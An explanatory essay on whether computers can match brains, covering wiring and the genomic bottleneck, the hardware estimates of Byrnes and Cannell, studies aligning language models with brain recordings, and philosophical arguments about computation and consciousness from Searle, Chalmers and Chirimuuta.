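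It is less obvious how much a brain would lose from the milder shuffle, but the fine wiring is not random. *Sequencing the Connectome* describes experiments by Edward Callaway's group on neighbouring neurons in one layer of the visual cortex. Pairs that were connected to each other also shared input from single neurons in another layer, while unconnected pairs did not. Other researchers looked at groups of three cortical neurons, which can connect in 16 ways, and found several of these arrangements more often than would be expected by chance.

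But not every detail of a nonrandom pattern has to matter. At a meeting described in *EMBO Conference Series on the Assembly and Function of Neuronal Circuits*, the neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky argued that random connections may even be an efficient way to encode sensory information. So shuffling local connections might do little harm in some places and a lot in others.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) shuffled the weights of an artificial neural network that could recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. The network had about 636,000 weights and other adjustable numbers, so it needed roughly 1.3 million FLOPs per picture both before and after the shuffle. When they trained the shuffled network, it learned unusually fast, so the mix of strong and weak weights was of some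 use even with each weight in the wrong place.

### What learning changes

The same digit-reading network identifies 10% of digits correctly with random weights and about 98% after ordinary training. Training changes only the values of the weights, and the units, the layout and the operations per picture stay the same.

For brains, the corresponding claim is a well-supported hypothesis. Seung lists four ways a connectome can change: synapses can strengthen or weaken, synapses can appear or disappear, neurons can grow or lose branches, and whole neurons can be added or lost. He concedes that no one is sure how each contributes to learning a skill or remembering something. But the argument depends on a much weaker claim than "I am my connectome", which is that people can gain abilities without a matching gain in brain mass, and nobody expects a brain to grow heavier in proportion to what its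 owner learns.

If two brains can have the same capacity but differ in ability, then capacity doesn't determine ability, though it may still limit it. For example, a roundworm's 302 neurons probably couldn't support reading, however they were connected. As Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning*, a network with more connections can represent more complicated relations between inputs and outputs, although it also tends to need more data to learn them well.

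### What corresponds to wiring in a computer

A brain's wiring is part of its tissue, but a computer running a neural network stores each connection as a weight in memory, with no physical wire between the units. The architecture, which determines which units take input from which, is part of the program. Zador describes a network of N units that are all connected to each other. One threshold per unit and N² connection strengths, or N + N² numbers in total, fully specify it.

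So a brain's wiring corresponds mostly to a computer's software. The wiring argument refutes the claim that hardware alone makes a machine intelligent, since a chip does as many operations with random weights as with trained ones. But it gives no reason to think that a computer with the right architecture and weights couldn't do what a brain does. Moravec and Carlsmith could accept all four steps of the argument, because both agree that hardware needs suitable software. The argument is a problem for someone who concludes that a machine is as intelligent as a person just because it has as many FLOP/s as a brain.

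Engineers have already used some ideas about the brain's wiring in software. *Neuronal “parts list” and wiring diagram for a visual system* explains that convolutional networks were inspired by wiring diagrams that the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed in 1962 for cells in the visual cortex. In a convolutional network, each unit in a layer takes input from a small patch of the image, and the program reuses the same weights for every patch. Hubel and Wiesel's diagrams were useful to engineers even though they were rough hypotheses and no one had traced the connections directly.

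Zador makes the stronger claim that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match it. He compares this to flight, where an airliner is faster than a bird but can't dive into water for a fish. The shuffled brain doesn't support this claim about which software would work. Random wiring would ruin a brain, but that doesn't show how many other arrangements would work.

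### How much information the wiring holds

If wiring can be stored as software, one can work out how large the file would be. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the list of targets comes to

10¹⁴ × 36.3 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 450 terabytes. Zador gets nearly the same number from 100 billion neurons and 37 bits per synapse. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of the usual range, the list would be ten times as long.

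The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The list of targets is about 600,000 times too big to fit. The roundworm's wiring fits easily in its genome, which can hold about 200 million bits, because a table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which takes only 302², or about 91,000, bits. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

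People sometimes overstate how much larger the human connectome is than the genome. EyeWire's *I am my connectome*, a page from Seung's mapping project, states that the connectome has a million times more connections than the genome has letters. Since the genome has about 3 billion letters, that would require 3 × 10¹⁵ synapses, 3 to 30 times the usual estimates.

The figure of 450 terabytes is an upper bound on the storage needed to list the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses, because it treats every neuron in the brain as an equally likely target for every synapse. If each synapse could reach only 100,000 nearby neurons, naming its target would take 17 bits and the list would shrink to about 210 terabytes. Patterns like the common arrangements of three neurons shorten it further, because the list can omit whatever a rule already predicts. But the list leaves out the strengths of the synapses, which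 would add a few bits each.

More importantly, the calculation estimates the information needed to record one particular brain exactly. Growing a working brain could take far less, because many different wirings might work equally well.

Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring and not the wiring itself. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. Growing fibres can also find their targets by chemical markers on other cells, and the cortex may consist of one basic circuit copied many times. A rule can even call for learning, as in Zador's example "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", which is short but specifies a very complicated network.

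Repetition and chance can fill in an enormous amount of wiring without any information from outside, so experience need not supply everything that doesn't fit in the genome. Zador uses the genome to argue that much of what animals do is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. On his account, rules that produce useful wiring evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and each generation passes them on through what he calls the genomic bottleneck.

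Learning then builds on the innate wiring. Rats have neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place, and pups use them to form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. Rats are born with the tendency to form maps, but they learn each map from experience. Brown describes how Hebb had reached a similar view after studying people with brain injuries, concluding that intelligence was a product of innate ability and experience. Hebb also raised rats at home as pets and found that they became better at mazes as adults.

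### Growing a network from a small genome

Zador and his colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network that works before it learns anything. In the experiments that Shuvaev and colleagues report, one network does a task and a much smaller one serves as its genome. Every unit in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the large network.

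The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and started again. For handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times. Then they tested the rebuilt network without further training.

| Task | Reduction in stored numbers | Result before further training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
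| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | about 98% after ordinary training |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 10% by guessing |
| Colour photographs, ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% after ordinary training |
| The video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | nearly as good as after training | |

So a network's 636,000 weights could be generated from fewer than 2,000 numbers, with the network still doing almost as well as a fully trained one. Good performance didn't require the exact value of every connection, but it did depend on how the weights were arranged, since the network did no better than chance when they were shuffled.

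The benefit was mostly a better start. On the photographs, a network grown from the small genome didn't learn any faster than an ordinary one that had reached the same score. The innate wiring also didn't always help with a new task. A network initially wired to read digits was somewhat slower to learn to recognise clothes than one that started from random weights. But when the task changed from photographs of objects to pictures of house numbers, the small genome helped as much as copying every weight, with 92 times fewer numbers.

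Compression also seemed to discourage odd solutions. Ordinary training often taught a simulated cheetah to move by tumbling or sliding on its back, while networks compressed only about fivefold learned to run normally. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, the runners adapted faster.

These results support the idea that a short description can produce useful wiring, but they don't show that the method resembles evolution. After each round, the researchers wrote what the large network had learned back into its genome. Animals don't do this, and the researchers call it biologically unrealistic. They also fixed the layout of the layers in advance. The largest reduction, about 3,500-fold, is far short of the 600,000-fold reduction a human brain would need, though they calculate that the smallest possible genome grows much more slowly than the network it describes.

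The starting program for a human brain fits in under a gigabyte, so the software for an intelligent machine might not have to be enormous. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that program, and a person still needs years of growth and experience to develop an adult mind.

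## The view that the algorithm matters more than hardware or exact wiring

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for turning inputs into outputs. If the algorithm view is right, a machine that learned the way a brain does could develop similar abilities on quite different hardware. It would learn its own weights, so it wouldn't need a copy of anyone's connectome.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the classic account of how a method differs from the machine that carries it out. His example, which Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, works through in detail, is a supermarket cash register, described at three levels:

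- **The task** is what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price.
- **The algorithm** is a way of writing numbers and a procedure for handling them. The register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry.
- **The physical means** is whatever carries out the procedure, such as wires and transistors.

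A child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, though the physical means are very different. Another register could do the same task with a different algorithm, for example by adding in binary. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as the possibility of realizing a theory at one level in several ways at the level below.

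Marr described the levels as coupled, "but only loosely", and noted that some algorithms suit some hardware better than others. Nerve fibres grow in three dimensions, so a brain has room for about 10,000 connections per neuron. Wires on a chip mostly lie flat, which leaves room for far fewer, so a chip often works better taking steps one at a time where a brain would take many at once.

### How much hardware the brain's algorithm would need

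Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to work out what it would take to run the brain's algorithm on a computer. He thinks the neocortex is a fairly uniform learning machine. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he describes it as finding patterns in its inputs, outputs and rewards, building a model that predicts them, and using the model to choose actions that bring more reward.

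Simulating neurons may be an inefficient way to get intelligence. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes compares it to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. This takes vastly longer than having the laptop multiply them directly, which takes a few clock cycles.

The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s, 25-megahertz computers ran the same games with small flaws.

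Byrnes also suspects that much of the brain's machinery compensates for the limits of neurons. He thinks the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is mostly a workaround for slow nerve signals. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches probably each have to learn to detect edges, whereas a convolutional network learns this once because it shares weights.

He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses, but prefers the lower figures for synapses and firing rates, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ arrivals a second. He allows one FLOP for each, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100, because some of what a neuron does with its inputs looks like simple "and" and "or" operations. He expects that running the algorithm directly would greatly reduce the computation needed, perhaps a hundredfold, though he admits he doesn't justify this factor. So he regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a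 very conservative upper limit. An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

His memory estimate is more surprising. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which Byrnes guesses would compress to 100 gigabytes. He also guesses that it holds 100 times as much knowledge of language and facts as any person, so a person's share would be 1 gigabyte. If that knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores

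100 GB ÷ 100 × 10 = 10 GB.

Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, this is about a thousandth of a bit each. Byrnes thinks that's possible because synapses also calculate, and a fact that takes part in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through everything the person knows 100 times a second.

Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that one gaming computer with this card could run an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as John von Neumann. His estimate covers only running the AI, a few years after someone has worked out how to build it. The median forecast on the website Metaculus for a less demanding kind of human-level AI was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times Byrnes's figure.

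The memory estimate is the weakest part of the argument. One reader objected that it assumes a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level language requires, which is the hardest thing to establish. Another pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, well above the 16 he had assumed for the card, but he kept the 75% figure because he thought his other guesses left enough margin.

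### Cannell's case that the brain is hard to beat

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and brains, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power and a human lifetime of experience. The main reason is the cost of moving data. He puts a brain's synaptic strengths at about 10¹⁵ bits. A graphics chip would have to fetch them from memory about 3 centimetres away, and moving a bit one nanometre along a wire takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so going through all of them once would take

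10¹⁵ bits × 3 × 10⁷ nm × 10⁻¹⁹ J = 3,000 joules.

Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain doesn't need that much power because each synapse stores and uses its strength in the same place, and only the neurons' outputs have to travel.

Cannell thinks the brain's slowness is efficient too. Neurons are about a million times slower than chips, but a brain running at a chip's speed would give off about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun. People recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, which is only enough time for neurons to take a dozen to a hundred steps. Cannell infers that the brain's methods already use close to the fewest possible steps, and that the fastest thinking machines will therefore have to be like brains.

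In the comments on Byrnes's estimate, Cannell objected that 10¹⁴ operations a second at synapses would need about 10¹⁴ bytes a second from memory, which would take 100 of the cards to supply. Byrnes replied that the card only has to read the compressed knowledge. Cannell answered that compression has a drawback, because a compact network uses all its weights for every answer, while a large sparse one can leave most of its weights idle.

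Byrnes tested this against GPT-3. He estimated that running it once forwards and once backwards takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and that the tenth of the cortex related to language uses ten times as much in 0.3 seconds. Cannell redid the calculation and found the two roughly equal. But both assumed, without any measurement, that one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought.

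Cannell and Byrnes disagree less than it seems. Cannell accepts that chips could run the brain's algorithm, and estimates that about 1,000 graphics chips could run about 1,000 brain-sized minds at once, using a kilowatt or less each. Byrnes doesn't mind if machines are wasteful, since a computer that used 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour in electricity. If Cannell is right about memory, one gaming computer isn't enough, but the algorithm could still matter more than the hardware. Cannell also limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, and concedes that brains are probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

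### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues by comparison with flight that an efficient brain might be a poor guide to how hard it is to build an intelligent machine. In the late 19th century, many things about birds were still unexplained, such as how buzzards soar without flapping. People nevertheless built aeroplanes at about the time when engines reached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo guessed this before he had the data, and the figures an assistant then collected for historical engines fitted his guess.

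He asks readers to suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be as capable as a person. Evolution still wouldn't have produced one, because a brain that large would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder. Evolution would instead have favoured a small, intricate, efficient brain, much like the one people have. So the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that a simple design would fail. Anyone who cites a special property of the brain as an obstacle has to show both that an intelligent machine needs it and that engineers won't soon find a way to provide it.

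Kokotajlo's argument is a good reply to people who only list differences between brains and machines. The history of flight adds little support because it is a single case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. Zador also compared intelligence to flight but drew nearly the opposite lesson, pointing out that an airliner can't dive for a fish. Both are right about aeroplanes, which matched birds at flying but not at everything else birds do. Kokotajlo's argument also leans towards the capacity view, because he thinks a working design becomes easier to find as networks get larger and train for longer.

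### Comparing language models with brain recordings

If a task largely determines the method for solving it, a brain and a machine might arrive at the same one without either copying the other. Cannell claims that this has already happened with language, and that the brain's language areas and language models mostly do the same computation on very different hardware.

To test this, researchers use a scanner or electrodes to record the brain activity of people listening to a story or reading. They give a language model the same words and save its internal activity as a long list of numbers for each word. Then they use a weighted sum of those numbers to predict the activity at each place in the brain, fitting the weights on part of the recording and checking the predictions on the rest. Because the recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would miss some of the variation. Many researchers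 therefore estimate the best score the data allow and divide the model's score by it, as *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) does with its own measure of similarity.

According to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the strongest language models in an early study explained close to 100% of the variation in brain activity that wasn't noise, and models that predict the next word better also tend to predict brain activity better. The review also reports that researchers took a test neuroscientists use to find language areas in people and applied it to 18 language models. Switching off the units the test picked out damaged the models' language far more than switching off random units. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the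 timing of the brain's responses.

The way researchers split their data explains some of the high scores. Brain activity changes slowly, so two sentences from the same passage produce similar recordings. If researchers assign sentences at random to fitting and testing, a formula can score well just by identifying the passage. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) tested this on a dataset that several earlier studies had split in this way. A set of features with no linguistic content, which only tracked which sentences were close together, scored higher than the language model GPT2-XL. When the researchers held back whole stretches of text instead, the pattern across the model's layers reversed, with the middle layers going from worst to best.

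*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* raises a similar problem for the claim that brains, like language models, predict the next word. Researchers had found that a word's features predict a listener's brain activity just before the word begins. But neighbouring words are related, so the earlier words could produce this result even if the brain isn't predicting the next one.

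In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared language models with brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages, but they did not consistently do better than an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The models' deeper layers did not match later stages of the brain's processing. However, the scanner took only one image every two seconds, which may be too slow to separate those stages. The main models were also versions of BERT, an older and fairly small type of language model.

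Marr's middle level has two parts, the way a system represents information and the procedure it applies. He noted that several procedures can often work with the same representation. If fixed word lists predict brain activity about as well as a full language model does, the model's score may mostly reflect which words have related meanings. That would be evidence that the model and the brain represent information similarly, but not that they use the same procedure. Word order is a better test of procedure, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* concludes that the models do badly on this test.

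The most negative result comes from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), a single-author preprint. Models had to beat several kinds of scrambled or random features, reproduce patterns shared by recordings from different brains, and pass further tests. None of the 146 overall comparisons passed. The pattern test can detect real similarity, since recordings from one brain passed it as a "model" of another recording in one dataset, but they failed it in a second. Even before the controls, only 35 of 414 predictions from language models had a positive score. The result is weak evidence against similarity between language models and brains, because other researchers regularly find positive scores and the processed data may have lost much of the signal.

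Lepori and Kay (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, give a better reason to think it does. A model's activity contains so many numbers that some might match brain responses by accident. Lepori and Kay broke the activity into separate features and found that the ones carrying the most general information explained brain responses best, which we would not expect if the match were accidental.

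Byrnes doubts that even a real similarity would establish a shared algorithm. He imagines scientists who have never thought of convolutional networks comparing the visual cortex with simpler networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They would find similar features in similar layers and might conclude that the cortex is one of these simpler networks. If it were actually a convolutional network, their only hints of the mistake would be its faster learning and its handling of unfamiliar images. So the recordings support the idea that different machinery can produce similar representations of language. They don't yet show that it uses the same method, and they provide little evidence about the many abilities that don't depend on the brain's language areas.

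### Nobody has written the algorithm down

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the brain's algorithm, so nobody can measure how much computation it would take to run. In *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, Byrnes admits that the algorithm is "as yet unknown to science". He claims that a fast enough computer with the right program could replace the 99.8% of neurons in the brain and spinal cord that don't directly sense anything or move muscles, and the person would manage just as well. No computer could replace a spleen that way. A commenter pointed out that this would still be true if the computer needed 100,000 times as many operations as the brain. So the brain could run an algorithm that can't be run efficiently on a chip.

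Byrnes replies that engineers can program a function without understanding how neurons carry it out. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he gives the example of a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls part of a lobster's gut. Researchers have its full wiring diagram, but after decades of work they still can't fully explain how it operates. Yet its function is just to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Byrnes thinks that whenever a circuit in the neocortex does something useful, people will be able to work out what that is and why it helps.

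The lobster example is of limited help here, because everyone already knew what a rhythm was. Many algorithms would fit the description of the neocortex's task, "learns to predict and then chooses what brings reward", but most of them would be useless. Byrnes says that his confidence is partly a gut feeling, and that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries. If his hardware estimate turns out to be far too low, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers missed an important principle the brain uses and made up for it with much larger machines.

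Researchers can test specific proposals about which algorithms the brain uses. Marr observed that different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio devised an algorithm for judging depth from two eyes, but experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain doesn't use it. They kept their theory of the task and wrote a second algorithm, which fitted the experiments better. Nobody has yet proposed an algorithm for the whole neocortex in enough detail to test it this way.

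## The view that living brains are not interchangeable with computers

Byrnes and Cannell both take for granted that the brain runs an algorithm. Critics who think a computer can't stand in for a brain either deny this or doubt that it is enough. They make three different claims:

- The brain doesn't compute at all, except in the sense that people can describe it as if it did.
- The brain computes, or at least processes information, in a way that only living tissue can manage at a reasonable cost.
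- A computer might do everything a person does and still not be conscious.

A person can hold any of these claims without the others. The philosopher John Searle defended the first and accepted the third, but thought it obvious that a computer could simulate a brain.

### Searle's argument that computation depends on an observer

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows a table of rules to read and rewrite 0s and 1s on a tape. A laptop has no tape, but it counts as a computer because engineers treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Other materials would also work, and Searle cites other writers' suggestions, including water pipes, trained pigeons, and an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese.

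Searle thinks people who call the brain a computer should worry that anything can count as one. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it must have certain physical effects, so not every material will work. A computer only needs states that someone can label 0 and 1, and people can label the states of anything. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same structure as the program.

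Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His main point is that 0s and 1s aren't physical features like mass, and exist only relative to someone who interprets the machine. Similarly, a rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only if someone uses it as one, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks. He compares asking how the visual system computes distance to asking how a nail computes how far to go into the wood.

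This argument differs from Searle's better-known Chinese room argument, as *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) explains. In the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules for answering questions in Chinese and still doesn't understand the language. Searle assumes there that a machine has symbols, but denies that this is enough for them to mean anything to it. In the later argument, he denies that a machine has any symbols except those people read into it.

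If Searle is right, there is no fact about how many operations a brain performs. Carlsmith's estimate would still hold, because it concerns how many operations a computer needs to do the brain's tasks. Searle accepts that a computer can simulate a brain, just as it can simulate the weather.

### Chalmers and Piccinini on what makes something a computer

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more exact version of the wall argument, which Chalmers (1996) sets out and criticises in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock passes through seven slightly different physical conditions, one for each minute. Putnam labels the odd-numbered conditions A and the even-numbered ones B, so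 the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same labelling method works for any automaton that takes no inputs.

The philosopher David Chalmers replies that the rock matches only the sequence of states in one run. To implement the automaton, it would have to go from A to B reliably, even if its surroundings had been slightly different. It would also need the right transitions for states that never came up in that run. If C leads to D under the automaton's rules, the rock must have a condition that counts as C, and putting it in that condition must lead to D.

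Chalmers then shows that even these requirements are too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, successive clock readings can stand for the states in one run of the automaton. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a run that begins from a state the first run missed. Enough dial settings will cover every state, and every transition will be reliable. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

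His solution is to use automata whose states have parts. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, requires each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. These physical parts must also affect one another as the rules specify. For example, three parts that can each be on or off have 2³ = 8 combined states. A rule table picks one of 8 successors for each of them, so there are

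8⁸ ≈ 17 million

possible tables. If all were equally likely, a three-part object would match a given table by luck about once in 17 million tries. With 1,000 parts that can each take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combined states, and Chalmers puts the chance of an accidental match below one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He sees no reason to think that Searle's wall would pass.

The philosopher Curtis Brown objects that finite automata of this kind without inputs still have trivial implementations much like the ones Chalmers wanted to rule out. This is a problem for the general definition, but less clearly one for brains, which take in signals all the time.

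Chalmers agrees with Searle that a physical object doesn't perform just one computation. The computer on his desk runs a text editor, a clock program and many smaller computations at once. A person's interests determine which of these they care about, but not whether the computer implements it. Chalmers has the better argument about the wall. Searle can still insist that a pattern of causes isn't a computation until someone interprets it as one, but then they disagree mostly about the word "computation", since the pattern exists either way.

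Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher, defines a computer by what its mechanism is for. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) describes his account and some of its critics. A computer's function is to handle states by a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of, which Piccinini calls medium independence. A mousetrap, by contrast, can have many designs, but all of them need parts rigid enough to hold a mouse. Laptops meet his definition of a computer, and arguably so do brains, while dinner plates and tomatoes don't. Some critics doubt that he can do without the older idea that a computer implements an abstract formal system.

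Piccinini argues that spikes are medium independent. He also takes the success of artificial networks in modeling the visual system as evidence that similar computations can run in very different materials. Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks this underrates the brain's chemistry, because what a neurotransmitter does at a synapse depends on the shapes of particular molecules.

### Chirimuuta on the cost of copying a brain

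The philosopher Zoe Drayson has replied that computation is medium independent by definition, so facts about chemistry can't show otherwise. Chirimuuta answers that people invented digital computers to implement formal systems, but brains did not evolve for that purpose. And even if the brain does implement a formal system, knowing this is little help if running that system elsewhere "would take a data centre the size of Asia".

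She therefore asks what is feasible. In her terms, a system is practically medium independent if some formal description of it meets two conditions:

1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, with the resources they can reasonably expect to have.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do.

She thinks ordinary computers meet both conditions, because engineers could in principle build them from other materials, with some loss of efficiency. She expects every description of the brain to fail one condition or the other. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run but leave out the brain's chemistry, including processes that govern learning. A description of all the relevant molecules might be rich enough, but simulating them takes too much computing to be feasible for the circuit behind even one mental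 task.

Her main argument explains why evolution would have produced a brain like this. Suppose two people signal to each other with a raised or lowered forearm. Each signal carries one bit. If they use the angle of the arm instead and can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits per signal. But the richer code is harder to transfer to another object, such as a lamp that only switches on and off. Getting more information out of a material requires using more of its particular properties, which ties the code to that material.

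Neurons take a lot of resources to build and run, so brains had to evolve to be efficient. Chirimuuta infers that brains use whatever signalling abilities cells already have. Brains do most local signalling with chemical reactions, which take little energy, and reserve spikes, which take more, for messages that have to travel far with precise timing.

Digital computers work the opposite way. Engineers use only two voltage ranges and spend energy, for instance on fans, to keep temperature and other physical properties from interfering. In return, people can reprogram the machine without rebuilding it. Chirimuuta cites about 17 watts for a brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, about 120,000 times as much.

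She concludes that human-like AI isn't feasible on digital hardware. By "human-like" she means having the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She doesn't expect chips built to resemble neurons to achieve this either, since they mostly copy the electrical signals and leave out the chemistry. She accepts that AI systems may have, or come to have, an alien kind of intelligence.

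The argument from evolution makes it plausible that copying the brain's own method would take a lot of energy, but it doesn't show that this would be too much. Animals have to live on what they can eat, while engineers can buy electricity, and Byrnes's figures suggest that they could afford to waste a lot of it. So Chirimuuta needs an estimate of how much computing it would take to copy the brain's chemistry, which she leaves to later research.

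It is also unclear how much of the brain's chemistry a copy would need. Chirimuuta mentions a very simplified model of the cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. If Carlsmith is right that only a neuron's outgoing signals matter for behaviour, a program needn't track every molecule. Chirimuuta can answer that many of those signals are chemical, and that each neuron has a set of sensors for them. Philosophy can't settle how much more computing power this would take, which is a question for experiments and better simulations.

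The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru made a related argument in 2026, which they call "biological computationalism". They accept that the brain computes, but think it does so in an unusual way. Spikes are separate events, but they arise from voltages and chemical concentrations that change continuously. Molecules, cells and whole networks all affect one another, so no level can be separated from the rest and treated as the software. The need to save energy also shapes how the brain computes. Milinkovic and Aru don't think consciousness requires carbon, and they allow that a machine made of something else might be conscious if its physics worked in a similar way.

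The brain's continuous change gives little reason to expect a computer to behave differently from a brain. A digital computer can approximate a continuous quantity as closely as anyone likes, and synapses are so unreliable that the brain is unlikely to depend on extreme precision. Continuity might still matter for consciousness, if consciousness depends on the physical process and not only on its results.

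### Whether a simulated mind would be conscious

Here, a being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being. Carlsmith deliberately left consciousness out when he defined the brain's tasks, so a machine could meet his standard whether or not it felt anything.

People who doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious often point out that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. But a program that simulates a pocket calculator does add. The question is whether a mind is more like a storm or like addition. Chalmers discusses digestion as a case similar to the storm. A stomach implements some computation, as every physical system does, but a computer running the same computation wouldn't digest anything. He thinks minds are different, and that anything with the right pattern of causes among its parts would have a mind.

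Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of thought but can't implement it. He adds that even if he is right, nobody has explained how or why feeling helps to produce what people can do.

In Chalmers's best-known thought experiment for his side, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with tiny chips until the whole brain is silicon. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the silicon brain has no experiences, the person's experiences must have disappeared during the replacement.

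The person's experiences might vanish all at once, but then a single neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none. Or they might fade, so that halfway through the person would see a pale red while sincerely insisting it was bright. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone whose mind is working normally could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that the experiences probably stay the same throughout, and that they depend on the pattern of causes rather than the material.

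In another version, the surgeons install a silicon copy of part of the brain beside the original, with a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch could change the person's experience of red to blue and back. The person would never notice, because the copy sends the same signals to the rest of the brain.

Critics dispute both the setup and the conclusion of the thought experiment. Chirimuuta's points about chemistry suggest that no chip could exchange all the molecules a neuron does, and so none could replace a neuron exactly. Chalmers's argument requires only that exact replacement be possible in principle, but if only living cells could replace neurons exactly, the thought experiment wouldn't show much about silicon.

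Others accept the setup but think experience could fade unnoticed. Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers can reply that those people's judgment is impaired, while the person with the chips reasons perfectly well. His argument makes fading seem strange but does not rule it out.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to machines that copy the brain's organisation in fine detail. It gives no reason to think that a program that produces the same behaviour in another way would be conscious.

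### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, also ties consciousness to causal structure, but it implies that a simulated brain would have almost no consciousness. Chalmers holds that a program can give a computer the right organisation because the contents of its memory affect one another in the right way, whereas Tononi counts only the effects that the computer's physical parts have on one another.

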